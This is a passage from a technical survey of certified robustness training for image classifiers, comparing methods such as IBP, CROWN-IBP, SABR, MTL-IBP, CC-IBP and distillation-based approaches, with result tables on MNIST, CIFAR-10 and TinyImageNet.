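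Removing the jumps from real relaxations is harder. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modifications, but improving continuity or sensitivity often made the bounds looser, and none outperformed IBP.

### Making tight relaxations trainable

Balauca and colleagues leave the relaxation as it is and smooth the loss instead. They replace the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights,

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + ξ), with ξ drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ.

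This average is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original loss does not grow too fast, even if that loss has jumps. On one small network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left a poor local minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so they estimate its gradient in two ways. The first method, PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite points and uses

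Σ ξᵢ [L(θ + ξᵢ) − L(θ − ξᵢ)].

The method needs no derivatives, so it works with non-differentiable relaxations, but it requires many loss evaluations. The experiments used 256 samples and started from networks already trained with PGD. The table shows certified accuracy for a three-layer convolutional network. The same branch-and-bound verifier certified all the networks, so the results do not depend on evaluating each network with the bound used to train it.

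| Data set and ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP outperformed CROWN in every row with ordinary gradients but did worse in every row with PGPE, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in the loss surface. The PGD starting point cannot explain this by itself, because the IBP networks trained with PGPE had the same starting point and got worse. But CROWN with PGPE outperformed IBP with ordinary gradients only at the two smaller radii.

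The second method, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at a few perturbed weights. With two samples, it only doubles the computation needed for training, and it can be up to 40 times faster than PGPE. But Balauca and colleagues note that it does not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss if the original loss has jumps. In the example with ReLU(x + w) + 1, at w = 0 and with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5 because of the jump, but averaging the slopes on the two sides gives about +0.5, which moves w the wrong way. If RGS helps, it is probably by evening out the smaller variations in the loss, not by removing its jumps.

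RGS improved certified accuracy, as the next table shows. The five-layer networks have 0.2 to 1.2 million parameters, and the seven-layer networks have 13 to 17 million.

| Data set and ε | IBP, 5 layers | CROWN, 5 layers | CROWN with RGS, 5 layers | IBP, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% | 98.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% | 55.99% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | – | 19.73% | 19.82% |

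On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from the tighter bound. CROWN with ordinary gradients was 7.8 percentage points better than IBP, and smoothing with RGS added only 1.8. Lee and colleagues likewise report that Wong and Kolter's bound tends to do best at 2/255. The advantage of loose bounds is therefore clearest at large radii, where more ReLUs are unstable, and it can disappear at small ones.

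A wider five-layer network trained with CROWN and RGS reached 59.3% on CIFAR-10, more than the seven-layer network trained with IBP. Balauca and colleagues could not train the seven-layer network with CROWN because evaluating the bound took too much computation. Kaulen and colleagues reported in 2026 that methods based on IBP still give the best results, but the leading methods combine IBP bounds with attacks.

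## Training on attacks and certificates together

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss but leaves larger networks hard to certify. IBP training minimises an upper bound, which makes networks much easier to certify but lowers clean accuracy. The most successful recent methods combine an attack and a bound in the same loss, and differ mainly in how they divide the computation between the two.

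### Attacks inside the network

COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) moves the attack from the input to a hidden layer. It encloses all the values the layer can take for perturbations in the ball, and PGD searches this enclosure for the point with the highest loss. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, interval bounds place both ReLU outputs between 0 and 1.1. An attack on this box finds the outputs (0, 1.1), where the margin is −0.1, although no permitted input produces them and the true minimum margin is 0.4. Training therefore also covers points that exist only in the relaxation, where a verifier using that relaxation has to rule out misclassification.

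Training against such points does not necessarily make the enclosure smaller. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that when the enclosure is loose, strong attacks on a hidden layer are easy to find, and the points they find lie far from the enclosure's boundary. COLT controls the enclosure with several additional penalties, while AdvIBP, the method proposed in that paper, includes the certified loss explicitly.

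IBP-R (2022) keeps the attack at the input and adds a penalty on the size of the relaxation. For each unstable ReLU with interval limits l and u, the penalty is proportional to u·|l|, which is twice the area of the triangle enclosing the ReLU. Like Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty, it discourages unstable neurons. IBP-R works well at small radii, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma lists its certified accuracy as 27.6%, compared with about 35% for the best methods that combine attacks with interval bounds.

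TAPS, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses IBP for the first layers and PGD for the rest. The attack starts from the box that IBP computes, and its gradient flows back into the box's limits. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing the early weights to shrink the box. According to Melis and colleagues, the idea is that the attack's underestimate of the worst case offsets some of IBP's overestimate.

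TAPS is slow because it runs a separate attack for each class. With ten classes, eight attack steps and a split halfway through the network, each batch takes as long as about 46 ordinary training steps, according to Melis and colleagues' formula. Attacking the whole network and computing one set of interval bounds takes as long as about 10 steps.

### A small box around the adversarial point

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, apply the bound to the whole network but to only part of the ball. Their method, SABR, has three steps:

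1. PGD finds a perturbed input with a high loss.
2. The method moves this point towards x just far enough for a box of radius λε around it to fit inside the ball, where λ lies between 0 and 1.
3. IBP carries the small box through the network, and the resulting margins go into the cross-entropy loss.

In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, PGD finds the worst input, (0.5, −0.3). With λ = 0.5, the small box has centre (0.5, −0.15) and radius 0.15, so it still contains that input. IBP bounds a between 0.05 and 0.65 and b between 0.35 and 0.95, which gives a margin of at least 1 + 0.05 − 0.95 = 0.1. Over the whole ball, the IBP lower bound on the margin is −0.1. With λ = 0.1, the small-box bound is 0.34, close to the true minimum of 0.4.

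This bound is useful for training because it usually contains much less error, but it is not a certificate, because a worse perturbation may lie outside the small box. Müller and colleagues split the loss into the margin at the centre of the box, which determines accuracy, and the radius of the output box, which training has to shrink. They found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the radius by 10 to 100.

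ReLUs make small boxes even more favourable. A very small box keeps its size at an active neuron and vanishes at an inactive one, so its average radius is multiplied by the fraction of neurons that are active. A very large box makes every neuron unstable and loses about half its radius. Trained networks tend to have more inactive than active neurons, so small boxes shrink proportionally more. Müller and colleagues prove that, if the inputs to a ReLU layer are skewed towards negative values, the average output radius grows faster than in proportion to the input radius, so halving the input box more than halves the average output radius.

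### Averaging the attack and the bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, found that a weighted average is enough. Let mᵢ be the margin against class i at the attacked input, and bᵢ the IBP bound on that margin over the whole ball. Their method CC-IBP averages the margins:

log(1 + Σ exp(−[(1 − α)mᵢ + αbᵢ])).

MTL-IBP averages the losses:

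(1 − α) · loss under attack + α · IBP loss.

A third version, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the losses. In each case, α sets how much of the certificate enters the loss. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it meets three conditions:

- for every α from 0 to 1, the loss lies between the loss under attack and the certified loss;
- the loss changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises;
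- it equals the loss under attack at α = 0 and the certified loss at α = 1.

SABR also meets these conditions, with its λ as α. The table shows the methods applied to the two-neuron network at ε = 0.3, with α = 0.5 for each mixture.

| Method | Margin in the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| Exp-IBP | – | 0.618 |
| CC-IBP | 0.15 | 0.621 |
| MTL-IBP | – | 0.629 |
| SABR | 0.10 | 0.644 |
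| IBP only | −0.10 | 0.744 |

The attack finds the exact minimum here, so all the mixtures overestimate the worst-case loss. In a larger network, a mixture can also underestimate it. De Palma and colleagues found that approximating the worst-case loss more closely did not necessarily give a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness, although earlier papers had generally tried to approximate it as closely as possible. This may be because a loss also has to favour weights with tight bounds, even if that makes it a worse estimate of the worst case. In the two-neuron network, the loss under attack is exact, but it is no lower for the equivalent one-neuron network, which is easier to certify.

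The same α can have very different effects in CC-IBP and MTL-IBP. Suppose the margin is 5 under attack, the IBP bound on the margin is −100 and α = 0.01. In CC-IBP, the combined margin is 3.95 and the loss is 0.02. In MTL-IBP, the loss is 1.01 because it includes 1% of an IBP loss of 100. For cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP loss, which may be why MTL-IBP tends to work best with a smaller α.

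De Palma and colleagues keep α constant during training, unlike CROWN-IBP, which changes the weights of its two bounds. In most of their experiments, the attack takes a single gradient step from a random start, so an update requires little more computation than in IBP training. The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where De Palma's later experiments, which follow the same setup, use eight steps and run the attack over a ball about twice as large as the one to be certified.

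### How much of the certificate training needs

The next table combines results De Palma reported in 2026 for seven-layer networks, though some of the IBP results may come from other architectures. The rows with α = 0 are the adversarially trained networks from the earlier section on verifiers. The middle rows are averages over six CC-IBP networks, and the rows with α = 1 are the best IBP results from earlier papers. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

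| Data set and ε | α | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | 0.01 | 79.8% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| | 1 | 68.1% | – | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | 0.5 | 54.1% | 36.1% | 34.9% |
| | 1 | 48.9% | – | 35.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0 | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| | 0.003 | 41.3% | 30.0% | 26.5% |
| | 1 | 26.8% | – | 19.8% |
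| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0 | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| | 0.005 | 26.4% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| | 1 | 16.0% | – | 6.1% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a weight of 1% on the IBP bound raised certified accuracy from about 1% to 64%. It lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by four percentage points and clean accuracy by eight. Pure IBP training lowered clean accuracy by another 12 points and certified fewer images. At 8/255, CC-IBP certified no more images than pure IBP, and its only advantage was five points of clean accuracy.

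The training schedules and optimisers differ between these rows, so they do not form a controlled experiment. The certified figures for α = 0 also cover only the first 500 test images, which are not always typical of the full test set. One of De Palma's networks reached 32.6% on the first 500 TinyImageNet images but 27.9% on the full test set, and on ImageNet64 a network reached 5.6% on the first 500 but 14.0% overall.

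Melis and colleagues varied α alone, testing eight values from 0.0005 to 0.05 with their own variant of MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped steeply. They note that earlier experiments with SABR and the losses of De Palma and colleagues show the same pattern. Too large an α therefore lowers even certified accuracy, because the restrictions on the weights make the network less accurate.

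De Palma used this pattern to retune CC-IBP. He lowered the weight α as long as certified accuracy did not fall, going from 0.01 to 0.003 on TinyImageNet and from 0.05 to 0.005 on ImageNet64. Compared with the best results in the 2023 paper, clean accuracy rose by about three percentage points on both data sets, and certified accuracy rose by 0.4 points. As is common in this field, he tuned on the test images, so the reported accuracies may be slightly too high.

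The best α depends strongly on the radius. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.01 for CC-IBP and SABR and 0.004 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, he used 0.5 for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP and 0.7 for SABR. On MNIST, Melis and colleagues used 0.0075 at ε = 0.1 and 0.5 at ε = 0.3.

Mao and colleagues found that the IBP box of an adversarially trained network can be about 1,000 times as wide as the exact box. A weight of α = 0.01 can therefore have a large effect, since one percent of that width is still about ten times the exact width. Training can lower the loss a great deal by tightening the bounds, but further tightening helps less once their weighted error is small compared with the margins. A small α therefore allows much looser bounds than IBP training does.

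### Why the proofs need branch and bound

If α is small, many interval bounds stay negative even on images where the network is robust, so a stronger verifier is needed to prove robustness. When α is near 0, even branch and bound fails. An α near 1 makes the network easy to certify with IBP itself but lowers its accuracy. De Palma and colleagues describe the best α as the one that makes the network verifiable by the chosen verifier while preserving as much clean accuracy as possible. A less precise verifier requires a larger α.

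Verification usually proceeds in stages. Melis and colleagues first run AutoAttack to find images that are not robust. They then try IBP, CROWN and a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of its lower linear bounds. They use branch and bound, which can take up to 400 seconds per image, only on the images that remain unresolved.

De Palma estimated the total verification time for his CC-IBP networks from the first 500 images. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 20 hours at 2/255, where α is 0.01, and less than 2 hours at 8/255, where α is 0.5. The larger α probably explains part of this difference, but there are also fewer images to prove robust at 8/255. The 50,000 ImageNet64 images would take about nine days. De Palma acknowledges that such a verifier cannot check each new input in a real-time system.

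### Copying the features of a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are still more accurate than networks trained on both attacks and certificates, whether or not the inputs are attacked. De Palma therefore uses an adversarially trained network as the teacher in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce the outputs or internal values of a teacher whose weights stay fixed. His method, CC-Dist, gives both networks the same architecture and compares their features, which are the values that enter the last linear layer.

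Let t be the teacher's feature vector for the unperturbed image and h(x + δ) the student's for a perturbed one. The ideal objective would be to minimise

max { ‖h(x + δ) − t‖₂² : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

As with the classification loss, an attack gives a lower bound on this maximum and IBP gives an upper bound. CC-Dist mixes them in the same way as CC-IBP. For each feature, it starts from the student's value under attack and moves a fraction α of the way towards each of the two IBP limits, which gives two values. It then takes the larger of their squared distances to the teacher's value and sums the results over all features.

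For example, suppose the teacher's value for a feature is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the IBP limits are 0 and 3. At α = 0.01, the mixed limits are 0.79 and 0.82, so the penalty is about 0.04 and depends mostly on the attack. At α = 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 1.9, and the penalty of 0.81 comes from the upper limit. The full training loss adds this penalty, multiplied by 5 and divided by the number of features, to the CC-IBP loss.

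The table compares averages over six CC-IBP networks and six CC-Dist networks.

| Data set and ε | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | AutoAttack, CC-IBP | AutoAttack, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 69.0% | 70.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 32.3% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
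| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 16.8% | 18.4% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

The improvement in certified accuracy is larger than the variation between runs in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Similar distillation also raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, it did not clearly help SABR or MTL-IBP, and De Palma did not test IBP-R.

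The students far exceed their teachers in certified accuracy, mostly because the student's loss includes IBP bounds. On the first 500 test images, the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255 reached 35.8% and its teacher 0%. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 32.6% and 17.4%. At 2/255, CC-IBP certifies 63.5% of the images without a teacher, and distillation adds less than one percentage point. The teacher mainly improves clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

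Giving the teacher more influence has a similar effect to lowering α. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a larger weight on the distillation penalty steadily raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy rose and then fell. Certified accuracy peaked at a smaller weight when measured with IBP or CROWN alone than with branch and bound. The distilled networks also took longer to verify, an estimated 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set instead of 20.

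### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Melis and colleagues use the teacher in a simpler way. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack term of MTL-IBP and leaves the IBP term unchanged:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x + δ) + α · IBP loss.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities under attack are from the teacher's probabilities for the unperturbed image. Its gradient with respect to the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's. The gradient in ordinary adversarial training has the same form, but with a one-hot vector for the correct class instead of the teacher's probabilities, so AD-CERT amounts to adversarial training with softer labels.

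Softer labels change the target margin. If the teacher gives 0.9 to the correct class and 0.05 to a rival, the KL term is smallest when the student's margin is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. Cross-entropy with one-hot labels has no such target, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother. AD-CERT is not expressive in the strict sense, because at α = 0 it does not equal the loss under attack.

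| Data set and ε | Clean, teacher | Clean, student | AutoAttack, teacher | AutoAttack, student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

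The students' certified accuracy is at most 3.3 percentage points below their accuracy under AutoAttack, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy only slightly. The main remaining drawback is lower clean accuracy, with a drop of almost 20 points for the student at 8/255.

Melis and colleagues estimated the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero because their verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to support that estimate on TinyImageNet. If the true certified accuracy were 17.4%, as for De Palma's teacher, about 15% of ten-image samples would contain no certified images.

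The two distillation papers disagree on whether the student should copy features or class probabilities. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist networks with the same code and teachers and checked them with the same verifier. Certified accuracy was up to 5.4 percentage points higher with AD-CERT, but their CC-Dist networks did much worse at the small radii than those in De Palma's experiments.

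| Data set and ε | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | CC-Dist, Melis and colleagues | CC-Dist, De Palma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% | 59.80% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60% | 34.55% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68% | 23.57% | 27.88% |

AD-CERT's advantage shrinks to at most 0.6 points against De Palma's own figures, and it disappears on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference. But when they tried four teachers at 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy varied by only about one point, so the teacher may not explain a gap of nearly five points at 2/255. CC-Dist also had higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT in all three of their comparisons.

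De Palma had also tested distillation through the outputs and found it worse than distillation through features, with 63.7% certified accuracy at 2/255 instead of 64.6%. But he applied the KL term to the mixed margins of CC-IBP, which include the interval bounds, whereas AD-CERT applies it only to the attacked input. The disagreement may therefore depend more on whether the distillation term includes the bounds than on the choice between features and probabilities.

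### Whether the teacher has to be robust

Both papers replaced the adversarially trained teacher with one trained only on unperturbed images, and certified accuracy fell in both cases. With CC-Dist at 2/255, the student's certified accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.5%, below the 63.5% that CC-IBP reached without a teacher, while its clean accuracy stayed at 81.5%. With AD-CERT at 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 35.9% to 35.4%, still above the 34.8% that Melis and colleagues obtained with CC-IBP. Each comparison uses single training runs.

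Matching a robust teacher on unperturbed images does not make a student robust. Melis and colleagues trained students this way, without an IBP term, using the probabilities of a PGD-trained teacher. Under AutoAttack, the student's accuracy was 30.7% at 2/255, compared with 72.4% for the teacher, and 0.5% at 8/255, compared with 42.5%. When the student matched the teacher's probabilities on attacked images instead, it reached 73.6% at 2/255 and 41.6% at 8/255. CC-Dist loses little by comparing features on unperturbed images, because its CC-IBP term already exposes the student to attacks.

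A more robust teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the usual seven-layer teacher with a residual network, which raised the teacher's accuracy from 47.2% to 50.9% on clean images and from 36.1% to 40.0% under a 40-step PGD attack. But the student's certified accuracy fell from 27.4% to 26.1%, and its clean accuracy by one percentage point. The residual teacher had trained for 30 epochs and the seven-layer one for 100, so training the residual teacher for longer might change the result.

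## The three routes compared on the same tasks

Most of the results so far come from papers that differ in their networks, tuning and verifiers. A fair comparison requires training one architecture in several ways and checking every resulting network with the same verifier. Few papers do this, and none of those discussed here covers every route.

### Norm penalties, attacks and certificates on MNIST

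An early comparison is in the 2018 paper in which Raghunathan and colleagues introduced their semidefinite bound on the gradient. They trained five MNIST networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and chose the settings of all five by the error under PGD at ε = 0.1. The training methods were:

- ordinary training;
- a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the weights;
- a penalty on their spectral norm;
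- adversarial training, which added the loss under a 40-step PGD attack with ε = 0.3 to the ordinary loss;
- training on the semidefinite bound.

Both penalties act on the weights whatever the data, so they belong to layer-wise norm regularisation.

For every network, they computed the semidefinite bound and two simpler bounds. The simpler ones limit the fall in the margin to

ε√d · ‖W‖ · ‖v‖₂,

where W contains the first-layer weights, v is the difference between two classes' output weights, and ‖W‖ is either the spectral or the Frobenius norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √d is 28, and at ε = 0.1 these bounds have to cover a Euclidean ball of radius 2.8. Croce and colleagues, by comparison, certified MNIST networks at a 2-norm radius of 0.3.

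The semidefinite bound was the tightest of the three on all five networks. The table gives its values at ε = 0.1 and also includes the network that Wong and Kolter trained on their linear bound. A bound close to 100% guarantees almost no robustness.

| Training | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound on the error | Linear bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
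| Linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |
| Adversarial | 11% | Far above 11% | – |
| Frobenius penalty | Above 35% | Fairly close to the PGD error | – |
| Spectral penalty | Above 35% | Above 35% | – |

Each certificate was useful for the network trained on it but not for the network trained on the other certificate. The adversarially trained network resisted the attack best, but the semidefinite bound could not certify its robustness. The bound was fairly tight for the network trained with the Frobenius penalty, but that network was easy to attack. PGD caused more errors on both norm-penalised networks than any attack could cause on the network trained on the semidefinite bound.

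Adversarial training did poorly partly because of the bound used. With the relaxation that the same group published later in 2018, a small PGD-trained network did about as well as two networks trained using certificates, though the PGD-trained network had more layers.

### One benchmark for attacks, bounds and hybrids

On larger networks, adversarial training has not caught up. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with eight methods in one codebase, tuning each method separately. It certified the results with the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

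Mao and colleagues also corrected a fault in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input by its mean and variance over a batch of images. Some implementations changed these statistics between the attack and the weight update, so the attack and the loss used slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues set them once per batch. They could separate the effects of the new code and the tuning in only one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where tuning mattered more. Earlier papers reported 93.1% certified accuracy, and the new code reached 93.2% with the old settings and 93.8% with new ones.

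Each table cell gives clean, empirical and certified accuracy as percentages. EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training, and STAPS combines SABR with TAPS.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7 / 72.4 / ≈0 | 78.7 / 35.9 / ≈0 | 46.8 / 33.2 / ≈0 |
| EDAC | 89.2 / 72.4 / ≈0 | 79.0 / 42.5 / ≈0 | 46.8 / 33.2 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.1 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 / 19.8 |
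| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.3 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.8 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.3 / 22.1 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 62.6 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.7 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.7 / 21.6 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 65.6 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 36.1 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.2 / 21.0 |
| STAPS | 77.1 / 66.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.5 / 35.1 | 30.6 / 22.6 / 22.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 67.7 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 36.0 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 28.5 / 27.7 |

The zeros in the first two rows come from tests on ten images per network, and the verifier did not reach a result for any of these images in time. De Palma's larger test supports the zeros for CIFAR-10 but not for TinyImageNet.

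At 2/255, replacing PGD with MTL-IBP lowers clean accuracy by ten percentage points and accuracy under attack by five, but raises certified accuracy from almost nothing to 64%. At 8/255, clean accuracy falls by 24 points and certified accuracy rises by only 35. The choice among methods that use bounds hardly matters at this radius. Over three training runs, certified accuracy averaged 35.2% for MTL-IBP and 35.0% for both SABR and IBP, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points.

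Mao and colleagues note that SABR resists attacks slightly better than PGD training at 8/255, but the PGD network in this comparison is weak. De Palma's seven-layer PGD network kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius, and EDAC kept 42.5%. A well-tuned adversarially trained network is clearly more robust under attack than any network whose robustness a verifier can mostly prove.

On an easy task, robust training reduces accuracy very little. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reached 99.2% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training. TAPS reached 98.5% certified accuracy, and the best adversarially trained network was 99.0% accurate under attack.

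The methods also tend to fail on the same images. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 2,350 of the 10,000 test images were not certified for any of the six networks trained with bounds. If the failures were independent, that number would be about 35. At 8/255, the count was 5,206. Combining several of these networks would therefore help much less than their separate scores suggest.

### How the verifier changes the ranking

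Mao and colleagues also certified the six CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 with cheaper verifiers. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| TAPS | 28.2% | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| STAPS | 0.7% | 30.9% | 64.2% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

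The ranking under IBP is exactly the reverse of that under branch and bound. IBP or CROWN-IBP training is the better choice when each input must be verified quickly, and the hybrids have an advantage only when a search is feasible. The choice among search-based verifiers matters far less. MN-BaB and another branch-and-bound verifier, OVAL, disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255.

Branch and bound can handle the hybrids' loose bounds because few of their neurons are unstable. Interval bounds show that at most 3.4% of neurons are unstable in the MTL-IBP network, compared with 1.3% in the IBP-trained one. Random perturbations within the ball switched 1.5% and 1.0% of neurons respectively, so the actual shares are at least that high.

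In the same sampling test on MNIST, adversarial training also left far fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training, but still more than certified training, up to three times as many.

### Whole trade-off curves

The benchmark includes only one network per method, although changing a method's settings could trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. If one network has higher clean accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, these results do not show which method is better. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers also tuned for different goals. The benchmark's networks were tuned for certified accuracy alone, while De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy. Most other papers do not state their goal.

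They therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network belongs to a method's front if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. To find the fronts, they ran an automated search with 300 training runs per method and task, varying all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the weight on the bound. During the search, they estimated certified accuracy with fast verifiers. Afterwards, they verified a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

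The table compares the benchmark's networks with points on the new fronts. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Training | *CTBENCH* | Front, highest clean | Front, middle | Front, highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 81.5 / 62.8 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 79.1 / 64.6 |
| | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 83.1 / 60.0 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
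| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 79.5 / 54.1 | 77.7 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 75.3 / 54.3 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 58.8 / 32.6 | 55.0 / 34.7 | 51.9 / 35.7 |
| | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 59.1 / 28.7 | 58.1 / 31.6 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 61.4 / 28.7 | 55.1 / 33.8 | 49.7 / 34.8 |
| | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 62.2 / 28.3 | 56.9 / 32.8 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
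| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.5 | – | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.3 / 23.1 | 42.1 / 27.4 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 32.4 / 20.7 | 31.2 / 21.0 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 34.2 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 | 31.9 / 21.8 |

In the benchmark, MTL-IBP beats SABR in both clean and certified accuracy on all three tasks. On the Pareto fronts, SABR is the better choice for high clean accuracy at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, while MTL-IBP keeps a small lead in certified accuracy.

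The largest correction is on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy shrinks from seven percentage points to two. The settings suggest that SABR had looked weak on this task largely because nobody had tried a small enough box. The benchmark set λ, the relative size of SABR's small box, to 0.4, close to the values in earlier papers, but the networks on the new front use 0.001 to 0.002.

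IBP and CROWN-IBP also improve, mainly in clean accuracy. Recent papers had trained them on the certified loss alone after the first phase, but the best settings in the new search keep some weight on the clean loss throughout. Part of CROWN-IBP's gain on CIFAR-10 may come from a change of method, because Kaulen and colleagues left out loss fusion, the shortcut that the benchmark used.

At 8/255, every method contributes to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP give the best trade-offs at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP give the best at high certified accuracy. The differences are small. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, tuned IBP reaches 94.0% certified accuracy, slightly more than any of the newer methods. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since the first IBP methods.

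The fronts also have weaknesses, because the search that produced them tried only values between 0.001 and 0.5 for λ in SABR and α in MTL-IBP. Several of the best networks lie at one of these limits. At 8/255, the benchmark's SABR network used λ = 0.7, which is outside this range, and its certified accuracy is slightly higher than the best on the new front.

The fast verifiers may also have led the search to reject good networks. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation along the front between certified accuracy under the fast verifiers and under full verification was only 0.33. The benchmark's best MTL-IBP network scored 23% with CROWN-IBP and 64% with branch and bound, so a search guided by fast verifiers could easily reject a network like it.

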